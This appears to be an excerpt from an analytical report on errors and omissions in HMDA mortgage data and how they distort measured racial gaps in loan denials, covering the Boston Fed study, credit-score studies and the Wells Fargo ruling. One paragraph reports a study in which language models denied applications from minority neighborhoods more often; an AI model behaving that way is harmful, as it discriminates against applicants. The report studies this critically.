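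Errors in race recorded by observation probably have little effect on a national denial rate. If lenders guessed wrong for a quarter of the 4% of records with observed race, 1% of all records would have the wrong race. That share could be much higher at a lender that takes most of its applications in branches. Lenders flag observed entries, so an auditor can drop them and see whether the gap in denial rates changes.

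### Income

Lenders report the gross annual income they relied on in the credit decision, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. This income may differ from what the applicant earns. Suppose $500 of the nurse's $6,500 monthly pay is overtime. One lender counts it and reports an income of $78,000 and a DTI of 44%. Another excludes it and reports $72,000 and 48%. Both records are correct, but a regression treats them as applicants with different incomes and DTIs.

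If a lender never reaches a decision, it reports the income it used in processing the application, which it may not have verified. A lender that denies an application early may also have relied on the applicant's unchecked figure. Recorded income can therefore be less reliable for denials and withdrawals than for loans, which means the error is related to the outcome the auditor is studying. Applicants may also raise the figure when they reapply after a refusal, as Elzayn and colleagues found.

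Mistakes in units are rarer but do more damage. HMDA gives income in thousands of dollars, so the nurse's entry should be 78. If a lender types 78000, her income is recorded as $78 million. Among 1,000 applicants who otherwise average $78,000, one such record doubles the average to about $156,000. The damage is worse in a linear regression, because that record accounts for most of the variation in income and pushes the estimated effect of income almost to zero. The model then hardly controls for income, even though income is included in it.

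Sorting income into bands, using its logarithm, and removing impossible values all limit the harm from errors. Liu and colleagues excluded data that probably contained errors and still warned that anomalies might remain. An auditor who removes outliers should set the rule before looking at denial rates, apply it to every group alike, and report how many records it removed from each group.

### DTI, property value and CLTV

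DTI has all the problems of the income figure, plus others from the debts. An auditor can catch the worst errors by estimating the mortgage payment, which is part of DTI. At 6.5% over 30 years, the payment on the nurse's $216,000 loan would be about $1,365 a month, or 21% of her income, so a recorded DTI of 15% can't be right. Denied applications have no interest rate, so the auditor has to assume a typical one.

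Two applicants with the same DTI may also owe very different kinds of debt. Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024) estimated housing payments for denied applicants in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At a given DTI, particularly a high one, Black and White applicants tended to have more non-housing debt than Asian and Latino applicants. Lenders may see housing and non-housing debt as different risks, but the DTI field combines them.

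The combined loan-to-value ratio (CLTV) can't be lower than the loan amount divided by the property value, so an auditor can check it against those two fields. For the nurse, that minimum is $216,000 over $240,000, or 90%. A recorded CLTV of 70% would be an error, while 95% would mean she has a second loan of $12,000. Regulators round both dollar amounts in the public file, so an outside auditor should flag only conflicts of more than a few percentage points.

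A lender may accurately record a property value that is itself wrong. If an appraiser undervalues the nurse's house at $225,000, her CLTV rises from 90% to 96%. If appraisers undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods, an audit that holds CLTV constant would treat the higher CLTV as a characteristic of the applicant and miss the part of the gap that undervaluation causes.

Withdrawn and incomplete applications have no debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio or credit score. An auditor who counts incomplete files as denials can therefore calculate a raw gap in denial rates but can't adjust it for them.

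### Denial reasons

Lenders can give up to four reasons for a denial, from eight standard codes and "Other". Horowitz and colleagues used the confidential file for 2018 to 2021 to find out whether these reasons explain why lenders deny applicants of color more often. They included only applications that were for conventional 30-year loans to buy a main home and that met the underwriting requirements of government-sponsored mortgage buyers such as Fannie Mae.

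In interviews, lenders offered two main explanations. One was that credit and employment histories differ by race in ways that a credit score and current income don't capture. The other was that loan officers may give applicants of color less help than they need, which would lead to more denials over paperwork.

Each explanation predicts a pattern in the reasons for denial. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between denied applicants and denied White applicants with similar credit scores, DTIs, loan-to-value ratios, loan amounts and incomes.

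| Reason for denial | Share of all denials | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient collateral | 22.8% | −3.3 | −1.6 | −5.0 |
| Incomplete application | 21.2% | −1.8 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| "Other" | 15.5% | +1.5 | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| Credit history | 14.6% | +2.8 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 14.1% | +2.5 | +0.6 | about 0 |
| Unverifiable information | 12.4% | +0.7 | +3.8 | +4.7 |
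| Insufficient cash | 11.2% | +0.8 | about 0 | +1.3 |
| Employment history | 4.9% | −0.6 | about 0 | +1.4 |

Neither explanation fits the data well. Lenders cited credit history only 11.6% more often for Black applicants than for White applicants, but Black applicants were about twice as likely as similar White applicants to be denied. Lenders cited employment history slightly less often for Black applicants. They cited incomplete paperwork no more often for any group of color than for White applicants, although they cited unverifiable information about 36% more often for Asian and Latino applicants.

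These figures cover only denied applicants, so a negative figure doesn't mean that a problem is rarer among all applicants. For example, if lenders deny Black applicants twice as often and cite collateral 14% less often when they do, Black applicants still face about 1.7 times as many collateral denials per application.

The evidence on paperwork is also weaker than it looks in the table, because lenders can close an incomplete file without denying it. They did so for 2.3% of Black applicants, 2.0% of Latino applicants, 2.7% of Asian applicants and 1.3% of White applicants. Applicants of color also withdrew more often. Horowitz and colleagues' note describes both outcomes as slightly more common among White applicants, which contradicts the figures beside it. Their sample left out closed and withdrawn files, so unequal help with documents could show up in those files and not in the denial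 reasons.

Some differences can't be explained with the data. Even among denied applicants with the same recorded debt-to-income ratio (DTI), lenders gave DTI as the reason for denial more often for Black applicants. The DTI field may omit something that lenders consider, or lenders may apply the reason unevenly, but the denial reason codes aren't enough to tell which.

"Other" is the least informative denial reason, and lenders used it more often for every group of color than for white applicants. Lenders must add a short explanation, but more than 28% of these entries contained words such as "requested" and "terms", often from a stock phrase meaning that the lender doesn't offer credit on the terms requested. Over a quarter mentioned a program, a product or ineligibility without identifying the program. Only about 3% referred to immigration status, which some lenders had suggested as a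 cause. The public file omits these explanations, so outside auditors can't see them.

About 85% of the denied applications listed only one reason for denial. If a lender refuses someone for both high debt and low savings but enters only the debt, the data will be missing the second reason. Small lenders with a partial exemption don't have to report any reason.

Research that treats the codes as the correct answer has the same weaknesses. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models 8,373 applications that lenders had denied in 2023. Each application came in two versions that differed only in the neighborhood's income level and minority share. Three of the models denied the version from the minority neighborhood significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. This finding doesn't depend on the lenders' codes.

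The models' reasons for denial matched the lenders' codes poorly, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that the models followed patterns of their own. But the models saw no credit history, employment record or savings, so they had no basis for several of the reasons that lenders use. Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of shared codes by the number of distinct codes in the two lists. One model gave more than two codes per denial on average, whereas lenders in the Minneapolis study gave about 1.2. When a lender gives one code and a model gives two, the agreement can't exceed one half, even if the model's reasons are sensible.

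### How errors in the controls distort the gap

Errors in the characteristics that an auditor holds constant don't cancel out, even if they are random. The recorded value captures only part of the true characteristic's effect, and some of the rest ends up in the coefficient on race.

The invented lender from the first section shows how much this can matter. With ten times as many applications, it decides 1,000 from each group, and its raw gap is still 13 points and its adjusted gap 5. Suppose it puts 10% of applications in the wrong DTI class, regardless of group or decision.

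| Recorded DTI | Group A: decided | Group A: denied | Group B: decided | Group B: denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% or less | 420 | 54 (12.9%) | 740 | 41 (5.5%) | 7.3 points |
| Above 43% | 580 | 166 (28.6%) | 260 | 49 (18.8%) | 9.8 points |

The adjusted gap, weighted by the number of applications in each class, is now 8.3 points, although the lender's decisions have not changed. Group A's low-DTI class now contains 60 applicants who actually have high DTI, and the lender denied them at the higher rate.

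For a linear regression with one control, the general result is:

expected measured gap = true adjusted gap + (1 − λ) × c × (mean of x in group A − mean of x in group B)

Here c is the true effect of the control x, and λ is the share of the within-group variation in recorded x that is real rather than error. If each point of DTI raises the denial rate by 1 point, group A's average DTI is 5 points higher, and λ is 0.8, the error adds 0.2 × 1 × 5 = 1 point to the gap.

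Random error in credit scores and incomes can exaggerate or hide a gap between groups, depending on which group has the riskier characteristics. Black applicants have lower credit scores and incomes on average than White applicants, so the error tends to exaggerate the Black–White gap. Asian applicants in the Minneapolis sample had higher incomes and credit scores than White applicants, so the error would tend to hide a gap between the two groups.

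The distortion matters more as the estimated gap gets smaller. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a study of recent confidential HMDA data, found denial gaps of only 1 to 2 percentage points after controls, and found that risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of that. Noise in the controls could produce a gap of that size. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the researchers also cautioned that the data could hide discrimination, because lenders report it themselves and the records of a lender that discriminates illegally may not reflect what it did.

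### How errors in race distort the gap

Lenders' wrong entries place some applicants in the wrong group, as a race proxy does, so random errors usually shrink the gap by the amount given in Xin and colleagues' formula. The table shows how random and other patterns of error affect the invented market from the previous section.

| Error in the race field | Black denial rate | White denial rate | Gap |
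|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400/2,000 = 20.0% | 800/8,000 = 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| 5% of each group recorded as the other | 420/2,300 = 18.3% | 780/7,700 = 10.1% | 8.1 points |
| 10% of each group decline to answer, and the lender enters White for all of them | 360/1,800 = 20.0% | 840/8,200 = 10.2% | 9.8 points |
| 10% of approved Black applicants recorded as White | 400/1,840 = 21.7% | 800/8,160 = 9.8% | 11.9 points |

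In the second row, an error rate of 5% shrinks the measured gap by almost a fifth. Most of the reduction comes from the 400 White applicants recorded as Black, who make up 17% of the recorded Black group. The 100 Black applicants recorded as White hardly affect the much larger White group.

For the same reason, the practice that the CFPB found at Freedom Mortgage, shown in the third row, barely changes the gap. It mainly cuts the recorded number of Black applicants, by a tenth, so it would distort a study of who applies to the lender more than a study of whom it denies. Errors usually shrink the gap, but they can widen it when they depend on the lender's decision, as in the last row.

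### The Boston Fed study and its critics

The best-known argument over HMDA data quality concerns the Boston study by Munnell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The 1990 HMDA data, the first to cover refusals by race, showed that lenders in the area turned down about 30% of Black and Hispanic applicants for home-purchase loans and 11% of White applicants. According to a Boston Fed (2020) retrospective on the study, lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and loan-to-value ratios.

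To collect the missing information, the economists asked the 131 most active lenders in the area for 38 more facts about every Black and Hispanic applicant and a random sample of White applicants, according to Browne and Tootell (1995), two of the four. The final sample had more than 700 Black and Hispanic applicants and about 2,300 White applicants. The Boston Fed wasn't the main regulator of these lenders, so its researchers could not inspect the loan files. Instead, they ran computer checks, looked through the data by eye and asked lenders to verify unusual values.

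In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues found that controlling for the additional facts reduced the ratio of the Black and Hispanic denial rate to the White denial rate from 2.7 to about 1.6. Black and Hispanic applicants with the same characteristics as the White applicants would have had a denial rate of 17%, compared with 11% for the White applicants.

Critics of the Boston Fed study objected to its choice of variables, the form of its model and how well the model fitted. They also argued that default rates were evidence against discrimination, and said that the data were full of errors. Reason's *Regulation* (1994), a magazine article, pointed to 43 applications in the Boston Fed's dataset that were recorded as both denied and sold to an investor, which is impossible. Of these, 40 came from Black or Hispanic applicants. The 1990 HMDA data, from which the Boston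 Fed had supposedly drawn its sample, had only 15 such cases, one from a Black applicant and none from Hispanic applicants.

With a denial rate of about 30%, roughly 210 Black and Hispanic applicants in the sample would have been denied. If 40 of those denials were really approvals, the rate would fall to about 24%, a drop of nearly 6 percentage points, which is about as large as the whole adjusted gap. Chance is unlikely to explain the concentration of contradictory denials among Black and Hispanic applicants, who accounted for 93% of them but less than half of all denials in the sample.

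The effect on the study's results depends on which field was wrong. If the lender had approved the loan and sold it, the recorded denial was false and the study overstated the gap. If the lender had denied the loan and someone filled in the buyer field by mistake, the error had no effect, because the economists did not use that field to analyze denials. The mismatch with the HMDA data may have arisen because the critics searched a different version of the data. Browne and Tootell wrote that the study used the lenders' final HMDA submissions.

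Browne and Tootell replied that most of the alleged errors were not errors, and that the real ones did not affect the results. They also reported that other versions of the model left the effect of race unchanged, unless the analyst split the sample in a way that removed most of the Black and Hispanic denials. They were defending their own work, but their point about splitting is sound. The sample had only about 210 such denials, and without most of them it has little power to detect a gap.

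Another complaint was about errors in the controls. In an exchange with Browne in the trade newspaper American Banker, Zandi argued that the study had measured the local economy badly by using the 1989 unemployment rate for decisions made in 1990. Prices of cheaper homes had also fallen by nearly 20% in 1990 in Suffolk County, where 60% of the study's Black and Hispanic applicants lived. If lenders were reacting to that fall, a control that missed it would have left part of its effect in the coefficient on race. Browne maintained that the results were very robust.

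Outside researchers then tested the result on cleaned data. Hunter and Walker used a sample about a third smaller than the original and found that race still mattered, but almost entirely for applicants with poor credit histories. Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) also found an important role for race in the revised study they published in the *American Economic Review*. The cleaning narrowed the claim from applicants in general to those whose files left the lender room for judgment, where Browne and Tootell had said discrimination was most likely to occur.

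## Credit scores and other details the public file withholds

Most lenders now report some of the credit data that the Boston economists had to gather themselves, but regulators keep credit scores out of the public file. Studies of the confidential file find that lenders deny Black applicants about 2 to 4 percentage points more often than similar White applicants. A recent study of the public file found a gap of 7.8 points, which is larger partly because the study had no credit scores and partly for reasons unrelated to privacy.

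### What regulators remove or round

When regulators first released application records, in 1991, they deleted the application number, application date and decision date. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added many new fields and required the CFPB to protect applicants' privacy. The CFPB concluded that it had to change or withhold any field whose publication created a privacy risk that the public benefit did not justify.

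The results are in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), guidance that it first released in December 2018 and that covers data from 2018 onward. The public file leaves out:

- the credit score or scores the lender relied on
- the result from the automated underwriting system (AUS)
- the application date and the decision date
- the address of the property
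- the loan identifier
- the identifier of the individual loan officer
- anything typed into the free-text boxes for race, ethnicity, credit-scoring model, denial reason or AUS name

Other fields appear with less detail.

| Field | What the public file shows |
|---|---|
| Loan amount | Midpoint of a $10,000 interval, and whether the loan exceeds the size limit for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
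| Property value | Midpoint of a $10,000 interval |
| Age | Under 25, ten-year bands from 25 to 74, over 74, and whether the applicant is 62 or older |
| Debt-to-income ratio (DTI) | The reported value from 36% to just under 50%; otherwise under 20%, 20% to under 30%, 30% to under 36%, 50% to under 60%, or 60% and over |
| Number of homes in the building | Bands from five homes upward |
| Income-restricted homes | Percentage of all homes in the building |

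The public file would show the nurse's $216,000 loan as $215,000 and her $240,000 house as $245,000. Her DTI of 44% would appear unchanged. So would her CLTV of 90%, because CLTV is not on the CFPB's list of fields to alter.

Rounding to $10,000 rarely matters in an audit, but the DTI bands can. García and Garriga tested whether applicants cluster just below a DTI of 50%, above which lenders deny far more often. Because they gave everyone in the band from 50% to under 60% a DTI of 55%, they found 734,261 applications within five points below the threshold and none within five points above it, so their test can't show whether applicants cluster there. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, two economists at the OCC, had exact ratios from the confidential file and did find a noticeable cluster just below 50% (*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, 2024).

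The guidance is not binding. The CFPB said it would begin a formal rulemaking in May 2019 to reconsider these choices.

### The argument over privacy

Someone could identify a borrower in the public HMDA file by matching it to county deed records, which give the borrower's name, lender, loan amount and address. The HMDA file gives the lender, approximate loan amount and census tract. If only one loan fits, the match reveals the named borrower's income, race and age band.

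In a 2017 paper funded by the Mortgage Bankers Association, Anthony Yezer argued that borrowers could be identified from public HMDA data. According to a reply by NCRC, he reported matching 72% of records in Montgomery County, Maryland. He thought minority borrowers were the most exposed, because a tract may have only one who fits a given description, and he worried that swindlers could single out older people with reverse mortgages. He recommended replacing HMDA with commercial data.

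NCRC answered that a criminal would have little reason to go to such trouble. Deed records come from more than 3,000 counties in different formats, and HMDA data appear at least nine months late. NCRC bought a sample from RealtyTrac, a property data company, for about 8 cents a record, with owners' names, addresses, loan terms and bankruptcies. Credit bureaus sold average credit scores for areas of seven to ten households for less than 2 cents each. But commercial files lack the borrower's race, so they could not replace HMDA data in fair-lending work.

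Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since the trade group's members bear the cost of reporting and NCRC relies on the data. NCRC's point about commercial files is persuasive for names, addresses and loan terms. Its other main argument, that nobody has shown a case of harm from HMDA data, is weaker, because victims of targeted scams would rarely learn where the scammer found their details.

Matching is feasible. In *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation study, Popick (2022) notes that researchers used to get credit scores by linking HMDA records to commercial files, though they could rarely match every record. NCRC itself accepted that an unusual applicant might be identifiable.

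Publishing credit scores in ranges would be a compromise, which NCRC suggested at the time and García and Garriga proposed again in 2026. A boundary at 620 would help auditors most. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a score of at least 620 in 2018 and 2019, and Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that lenders denied applicants with scores below 600 much more often than others.

### How a missing factor distorts a gap

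Leaving out a factor that lenders consider biases the adjusted gap if the factor differs between the groups:

bias = effect of the missing factor on denial × difference in that factor between the groups

The difference in the second term is between applicants who are alike in every recorded characteristic, so little bias remains if DTI and income already account for most of the difference in credit scores.

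Suppose an auditor compares applicants from two groups who have the same recorded characteristics. The lender denies applicants with credit scores below 620 far more often than others, and at any given score it denies group A 2 percentage points more often than group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a score below 620 | 15% | 5% |
| Denial rate, score below 620 | 47% | 45% |
| Denial rate, score of 620 or more | 7% | 5% |
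| Denial rate, all | 13% | 7% |

Suppose an auditor who can't see credit scores measures a 6-point gap in denial rates between two groups of applicants. A low score raises the denial rate by 40 points, and the share of applicants with low scores is 10 points higher in the group denied more often. Omitting the scores therefore inflates the measured gap by 40 × 0.10 = 4 points, and the remaining 2 points are the lender's unequal treatment.

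An auditor can also calculate how large a difference in credit scores would explain the whole 6-point gap. The share of applicants with low scores would have to differ between groups by 6/40, or 15 points. Anyone who finds that implausible has reason to believe that some of the gap is real.

Leaving out a factor can hide a gap in denial rates as well as create one. García and Garriga found that in 2024, lenders denied Asian applicants 2.0 percentage points less often than White applicants. After holding income and loan amount constant, they found that lenders denied Asian applicants 4.6 points more often, a gap that Asian applicants' higher incomes had hidden.

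### Gaps measured with and without credit scores

Four studies have estimated the Black–White gap using the credit scores in the confidential file. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev studied ordinary 30-year home-purchase loans with no government backing. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim 2022), a Minneapolis Fed working paper, covered a similar group but left out applicants with a credit score below 620, a loan-to-value ratio above 97% or a DTI above 50%. Popick estimated the gap separately for four types of loan. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, pooled purchase and refinance applications that had gone through an AUS and controlled for its recommendation.

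| Study | Data | Loans | Main controls | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Garriga | Public, 2024 | Home purchase, all loan programs | Income, loan amount, loan program, lender | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Confidential, 2018–2019 | Conventional purchase | Credit score, DTI, CLTV, lender | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Ky and Lim | Confidential, 2018–2020 | Conventional purchase, stronger applicants only | Credit score, DTI, loan-to-value ratio, income, loan amount, state and month | 4.4 | 2.9 |
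| Popick | Confidential, 2020 | Conventional purchase | Credit score, DTI, loan-to-value ratio, state, month, lender characteristics | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Popick | Confidential, 2020 | Conventional refinance, no cash taken out | Same | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Popick | Confidential, 2020 | Conventional refinance, cash taken out | Same | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| Popick | Confidential, 2020 | FHA purchase | Same | 6.7 | 4.4 |
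| Bhutta and colleagues | Confidential, 2018–2019 | Purchase and refinance through an AUS | AUS result, credit score, DTI, loan-to-value ratio | Over 9 | 2 |

In the confidential data, the adjusted gaps for Hispanic applicants are mostly between 1 and 2 points. The three studies that estimated adjusted gaps for Asian applicants also found gaps of 1 to 2 points.

The exception is FHA loans, where Popick's controls removed only about a third of the Black–White gap. The median credit score was 734 for Black applicants and 766 for White applicants on conventional purchase applications, but 664 and 673 on FHA applications. Because the two groups of FHA applicants had similar credit, controlling for it changed little. An auditor who looks only at conventional loans would miss the largest adjusted gap in the confidential data.

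Differences in percentage points can also mislead when overall denial rates differ. Ky and Lim's gap of 2.9 points looks small beside García and Garriga's 7.8, but lenders denied only 3.0% of White applicants in Ky and Lim's sample, so similar Black applicants faced nearly double the denial rate. García and Garriga's gap is an increase of two-thirds on a White denial rate of 11.7%, and Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's 2.7 points are an increase of about half on a rate of 5.3%. An audit should therefore report the White denial rate next to the gap.

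### What the 7.8-point figure measures

The missing credit scores probably explain much of the difference between 7.8 points and 2 or 3 points. Bhutta and colleagues cite two other studies that lacked credit scores and found gaps of 7 to 10 points. But García and Garriga's figure also differs from the others in ways that an auditor could fix using only the public file.

First, the figure covers only 2024, although the study runs from 2018 to 2024. Second, the regression does not control for DTI. García and Garriga write that the 7.8-point gap is between applicants with identical DTIs, but their table shows DTI only in a version of the model without lender effects, where adding it cut the gap from 13.9 to 11.1 points. No version controls for CLTV, which the public file also includes.

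The sample also includes manufactured homes, which are built in a factory and often harder to finance. García and Garriga's chart shows a denial rate above 60% for loans on these homes, compared with about 10% for site-built homes, but their text describes a difference of only 5 to 8 points. If the chart is right, even a small difference in how often Black and White buyers choose manufactured homes would affect the gap. Comparing applicants within the same lender removes part of this effect, because some lenders specialize in these loans. Restricting the sample to site-built homes would remove all of it.

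García and Garriga also give two figures for how much of the raw gap the recorded characteristics explain, at most 41% in the abstract and at most 30% in the introduction. Both come from the same table, which uses the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to estimate how much smaller the gap would be if the groups had the same average characteristics. With only income and loan amount, the explained share is 30.7%. Adding the loan program lowers it to 17.8%, and adding DTI raises it to 41.1%. None of these versions includes the lender, so none applies to the 7.8-point gap.

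Even the 41% depends on a choice of method. The table splits the 14.6-point gap into 6.0 points explained by characteristics and 10.9 points unexplained, which add up to 16.9. The difference is an interaction of −2.3 points, which arises because characteristics affect the two groups' denial rates differently. Counting the interaction as explained would lower the explained share to 25%.

García and Garriga report that even when an automated underwriting system (AUS) recommended approval, lenders denied 14.0% of Black applicants and 5.3% of White applicants, and that a gap of 6.6 points remained among applicants to the same lender. They describe the recommendation as part of the public data, but the CFPB withholds it and publishes only the system's name. García and Garriga may have read the codes for the system's name as recommendations. Their categories do look odd, since White applicants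 marked "Refer/Caution" had a denial rate of only 9.1%. In any case, an outside auditor cannot reproduce the finding from the public file.

### How strong a missing factor would have to be

Even the confidential file lacks some of what lenders know, such as savings, job history and past bankruptcies. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev asked how strong a missing factor would need to be to explain away their results. They measured its strength by how much of the variation in denials, and how much of the variation in race, it would explain among what remains after controlling for credit score, DTI and CLTV.

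In the version they tested, the Black–White gap was 3.2 points. A missing factor that explained at least 2.9% of the remaining variation in both denial and race would erase it. If a missing factor were as closely related to both as the credit score is, the gap would remain for Black and Hispanic applicants, but a factor twice as strong would erase it.

They conclude that a factor like the credit score cannot explain the differences in approval. That is true of the whole gap, but such a factor could still explain most of it. For Hispanic applicants they give the numbers needed to check. A factor like the credit score would explain 4.52% of the remaining variation in denial and 0.74% of the remaining variation in Hispanic ethnicity, and the threshold for erasing the gap is 2.29% of each. The share of the gap it would remove is

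√[0.0452 × 0.0074 / (1 − 0.0074)] ÷ √[0.0229² / (1 − 0.0229)] = 0.0184 / 0.0232 ≈ 79%

The Hispanic gap would fall from 2.0 points to about 0.4. Whether such a strong factor exists is a matter of judgment, because it would have to add that much information beyond what credit score, DTI and CLTV already provide.

Estimates from the public data are much more fragile. García and Garriga used a related test, which compares the influence of missing factors with that of the recorded ones. With lender effects included, missing factors would need only 0.37 times the influence of the recorded ones to erase the Black–White gap. They acknowledge that credit scores alone could plausibly have that much influence.

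A common shortcut is to look at R², the share of the variation in lenders' decisions that a model explains. Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) applied it to ten large lenders in 2024 in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*. They work for Cornerstone Research, which sells expert analysis to parties in lawsuits. The public fields explained no more than 56% of the variation in decisions at any of the lenders, and they warn that the unexplained part may include legitimate reasons for a gap between groups.

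A low R² is not itself evidence that the estimated gap is biased, though the warning is fair. A missing factor distorts the gap only if it differs between groups. If a lender denied applicants by lottery, the R² would be near zero and there would be, on average, no gap. In the studies above, García and Garriga's model with lender effects had an R² of 0.33 and Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's had 0.34, but their adjusted gaps were 7.8 and 2.7 points. The sensitivity tests are more useful because they take into account how a missing factor relates to race as well as to denial.

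### Discrimination, unrecorded risk or earlier bias

Researchers disagree about what the remaining 2 to 3 points represent. Bhutta and colleagues argue that they reflect unrecorded risk. Automated underwriting systems cannot use race in their rules, yet they recommended approval less often for minority applicants even when recorded risk factors were the same. On this argument, the systems must have been responding to something HMDA does not record, such as savings.

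They then measured how strict each lender was by how often it denied White applicants with given characteristics. Suppose 10% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants lack savings. A lender that ignores savings has no gap from this difference, while one that refuses everyone without savings has a gap of 5 points and also denies more White applicants. Unrecorded risk would therefore produce larger gaps at stricter lenders. They found this pattern, with a gap close to zero at the least strict lenders. Loans from stricter lenders also performed better than their recorded risk would predict, which suggests that the extra standards did measure risk.

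This evidence is good but does not rule out discrimination. The same pattern could appear if lenders whose staff make more judgment calls deny more White applicants and, because of bias, even more Black applicants. Bhutta and colleagues looked for other signs of bias and found no clear link between the gap and local racial prejudice, lenders' market power or whether the lender operated online. They did find that minority borrowers received worse service; for example, their loans were less likely to close on time.

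Ky and Lim interpret similar results differently. They stress that the gap persists in the most standardized part of the market, where government-sponsored companies publish their terms and an automated underwriting system makes the first evaluation of almost 96% of applications. When they fitted separate models for the 50 largest lenders, most had sizable gaps, so a few bad lenders can't account for the average gap. The gaps were smallest at independent mortgage companies and at lenders that sell most of their loans.

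Ky and Lim also cite Frame and colleagues, who found that lenders denied minority applicants 1.9 percentage points more often overall, but that the gap was 1.1 points smaller when the loan officer also belonged to a minority. This is harder to explain by risk alone, because an applicant's savings don't depend on who handles the file, although applicants who find a minority loan officer may differ from those who don't. Unequal help with paperwork, which lenders mentioned to Horowitz and colleagues, is another possible explanation.

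Lewis-Faupel and Tenev take a middle position. They say their adjusted gaps suggest a market-wide upper limit on the effect of discrimination in these decisions, but caution that the limit does not apply to any particular lender or group of borrowers. The limit also excludes anything that happens before an application. They cite an experiment by Hanson and colleagues in which mortgage lenders were less likely to answer an inquiry when the sender's name suggested a Black applicant. Bhutta and colleagues tested for this kind of discouragement with survey and loan data and found no clear evidence of it.

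Bias can also enter earlier, through the risk measures. Past discrimination that lowers a person's pay or family wealth also reduces their savings and raises their DTI. Credit scores often ignore rent payments, which Popick notes particularly disadvantages minority applicants because they are more likely to rent. Fannie Mae's AUS began to consider rent payments in 2021. In Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's sample, the gap fell from 8.4 to 2.7 points after controls for credit score, DTI, CLTV and lender. These factors account for 5.7 points of the gap, but that doesn't establish whether they are fair.

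An audit of whether a lender's standards are unnecessarily strict should therefore report the gap both before and after adjusting for these factors. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that standards stricter than the AUS's may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the credit risk.

### The Wells Fargo ruling

In 2022, Bloomberg used HMDA data to report that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black applicants' refinancing applications in 2020, compared with 71% at other lenders combined. Several lawsuits followed, and a federal judge merged them in 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*.

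The plaintiffs also used data beyond the public file. Their expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, controlled for the main underwriting factors and still found a statistically significant gap. The plaintiffs also narrowed most of their claims for damages to minority applicants whom the bank denied after an AUS or the bank's own credit-scoring model had approved them. They expected at least 119,100 people to qualify.

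On August 5, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let the case proceed as a class action, for reasons other than missing credit data (*Order re Class Certification*, 2025). The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the statistics but objected that nobody could know why the bank had denied these applicants without reading at least a sample of their files.

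The judge ruled this way because the plaintiffs had not connected the gap to a particular policy. They blamed the bank's underwriting software, but a central part of it applied up to 14,000 rules, and employees made the final decisions. The plaintiffs pointed out that the bank had identified three possible proxies for race in its scoring model: serious past delinquencies, the age of the applicant's credit accounts and recent credit inquiries. The judge replied that the plaintiffs had to show that something in the system had caused the gap, rather than leave the bank to explain it.

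Adding control variables would not have solved this problem. An auditor who suspects one of those three inputs would need the bank's scoring model to see which applicants it would have approved without that input. Auditors can use HMDA data to decide where to look, and Chernin and colleagues recommend this as a first step before examiners read loan files. Their firm benefits when cases need detailed analysis, but regulators' own examination procedures follow the same order.

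The judge did not decide whether Wells Fargo had discriminated. He let the individual plaintiffs' claims continue, and the bank's request to dismiss them without a trial remained pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing when it last updated its docket in July 2026.

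## Fairness measures that need an outcome HMDA does not record

HMDA records the lender's decision, but neither the public nor the confidential file shows whether borrowers repaid. Several fairness measures compare lenders' decisions with what borrowers later did, so an auditor with only HMDA data cannot compute them. Some researchers get repayment outcomes by matching HMDA loans to payment records. Many machine-learning researchers instead treat the lender's decision as the right answer, which can make a biased model look perfectly fair.

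### Which measures HMDA data can support

Two common fairness measures use only lending decisions. Statistical parity requires equal denial rates, so the raw gap measures any violation. Conditional statistical parity requires equal denial rates among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, which corresponds to an adjusted gap of zero. The other common measures depend on default, which researchers usually define as falling at least 90 days behind on payments.

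| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Does HMDA suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rate | Yes |
| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rate among applicants with the same characteristics | Yes, for the characteristics in the file |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | Denial rate among applicants who would repay, and approval rate among those who would default | No, it needs repayment for everyone, including denied applicants |
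| Calibration | Default rate among people with the same predicted risk | No, it needs repayment and a risk score |
| Predictive parity | Default rate among approved borrowers | No, it needs repayment on approved loans |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rate among borrowers who only just qualified | No, it needs repayment and a way to find those borrowers |

Even with repayment data, some of these measures are poor tests of a lender's fairness. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Half of group A's approved borrowers have a risk of 8% and half a risk of 2%, so 5% default. A quarter of group B's approved borrowers have a risk of 8% and the rest a risk of 2%, so 3.5% default. The lender applied the same standard to both groups, but predictive parity fails because their default rates differ. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The marginal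 outcome test tries to avoid it by comparing only borrowers close to the cutoff.

### Why researchers must assume what denied applicants would have done

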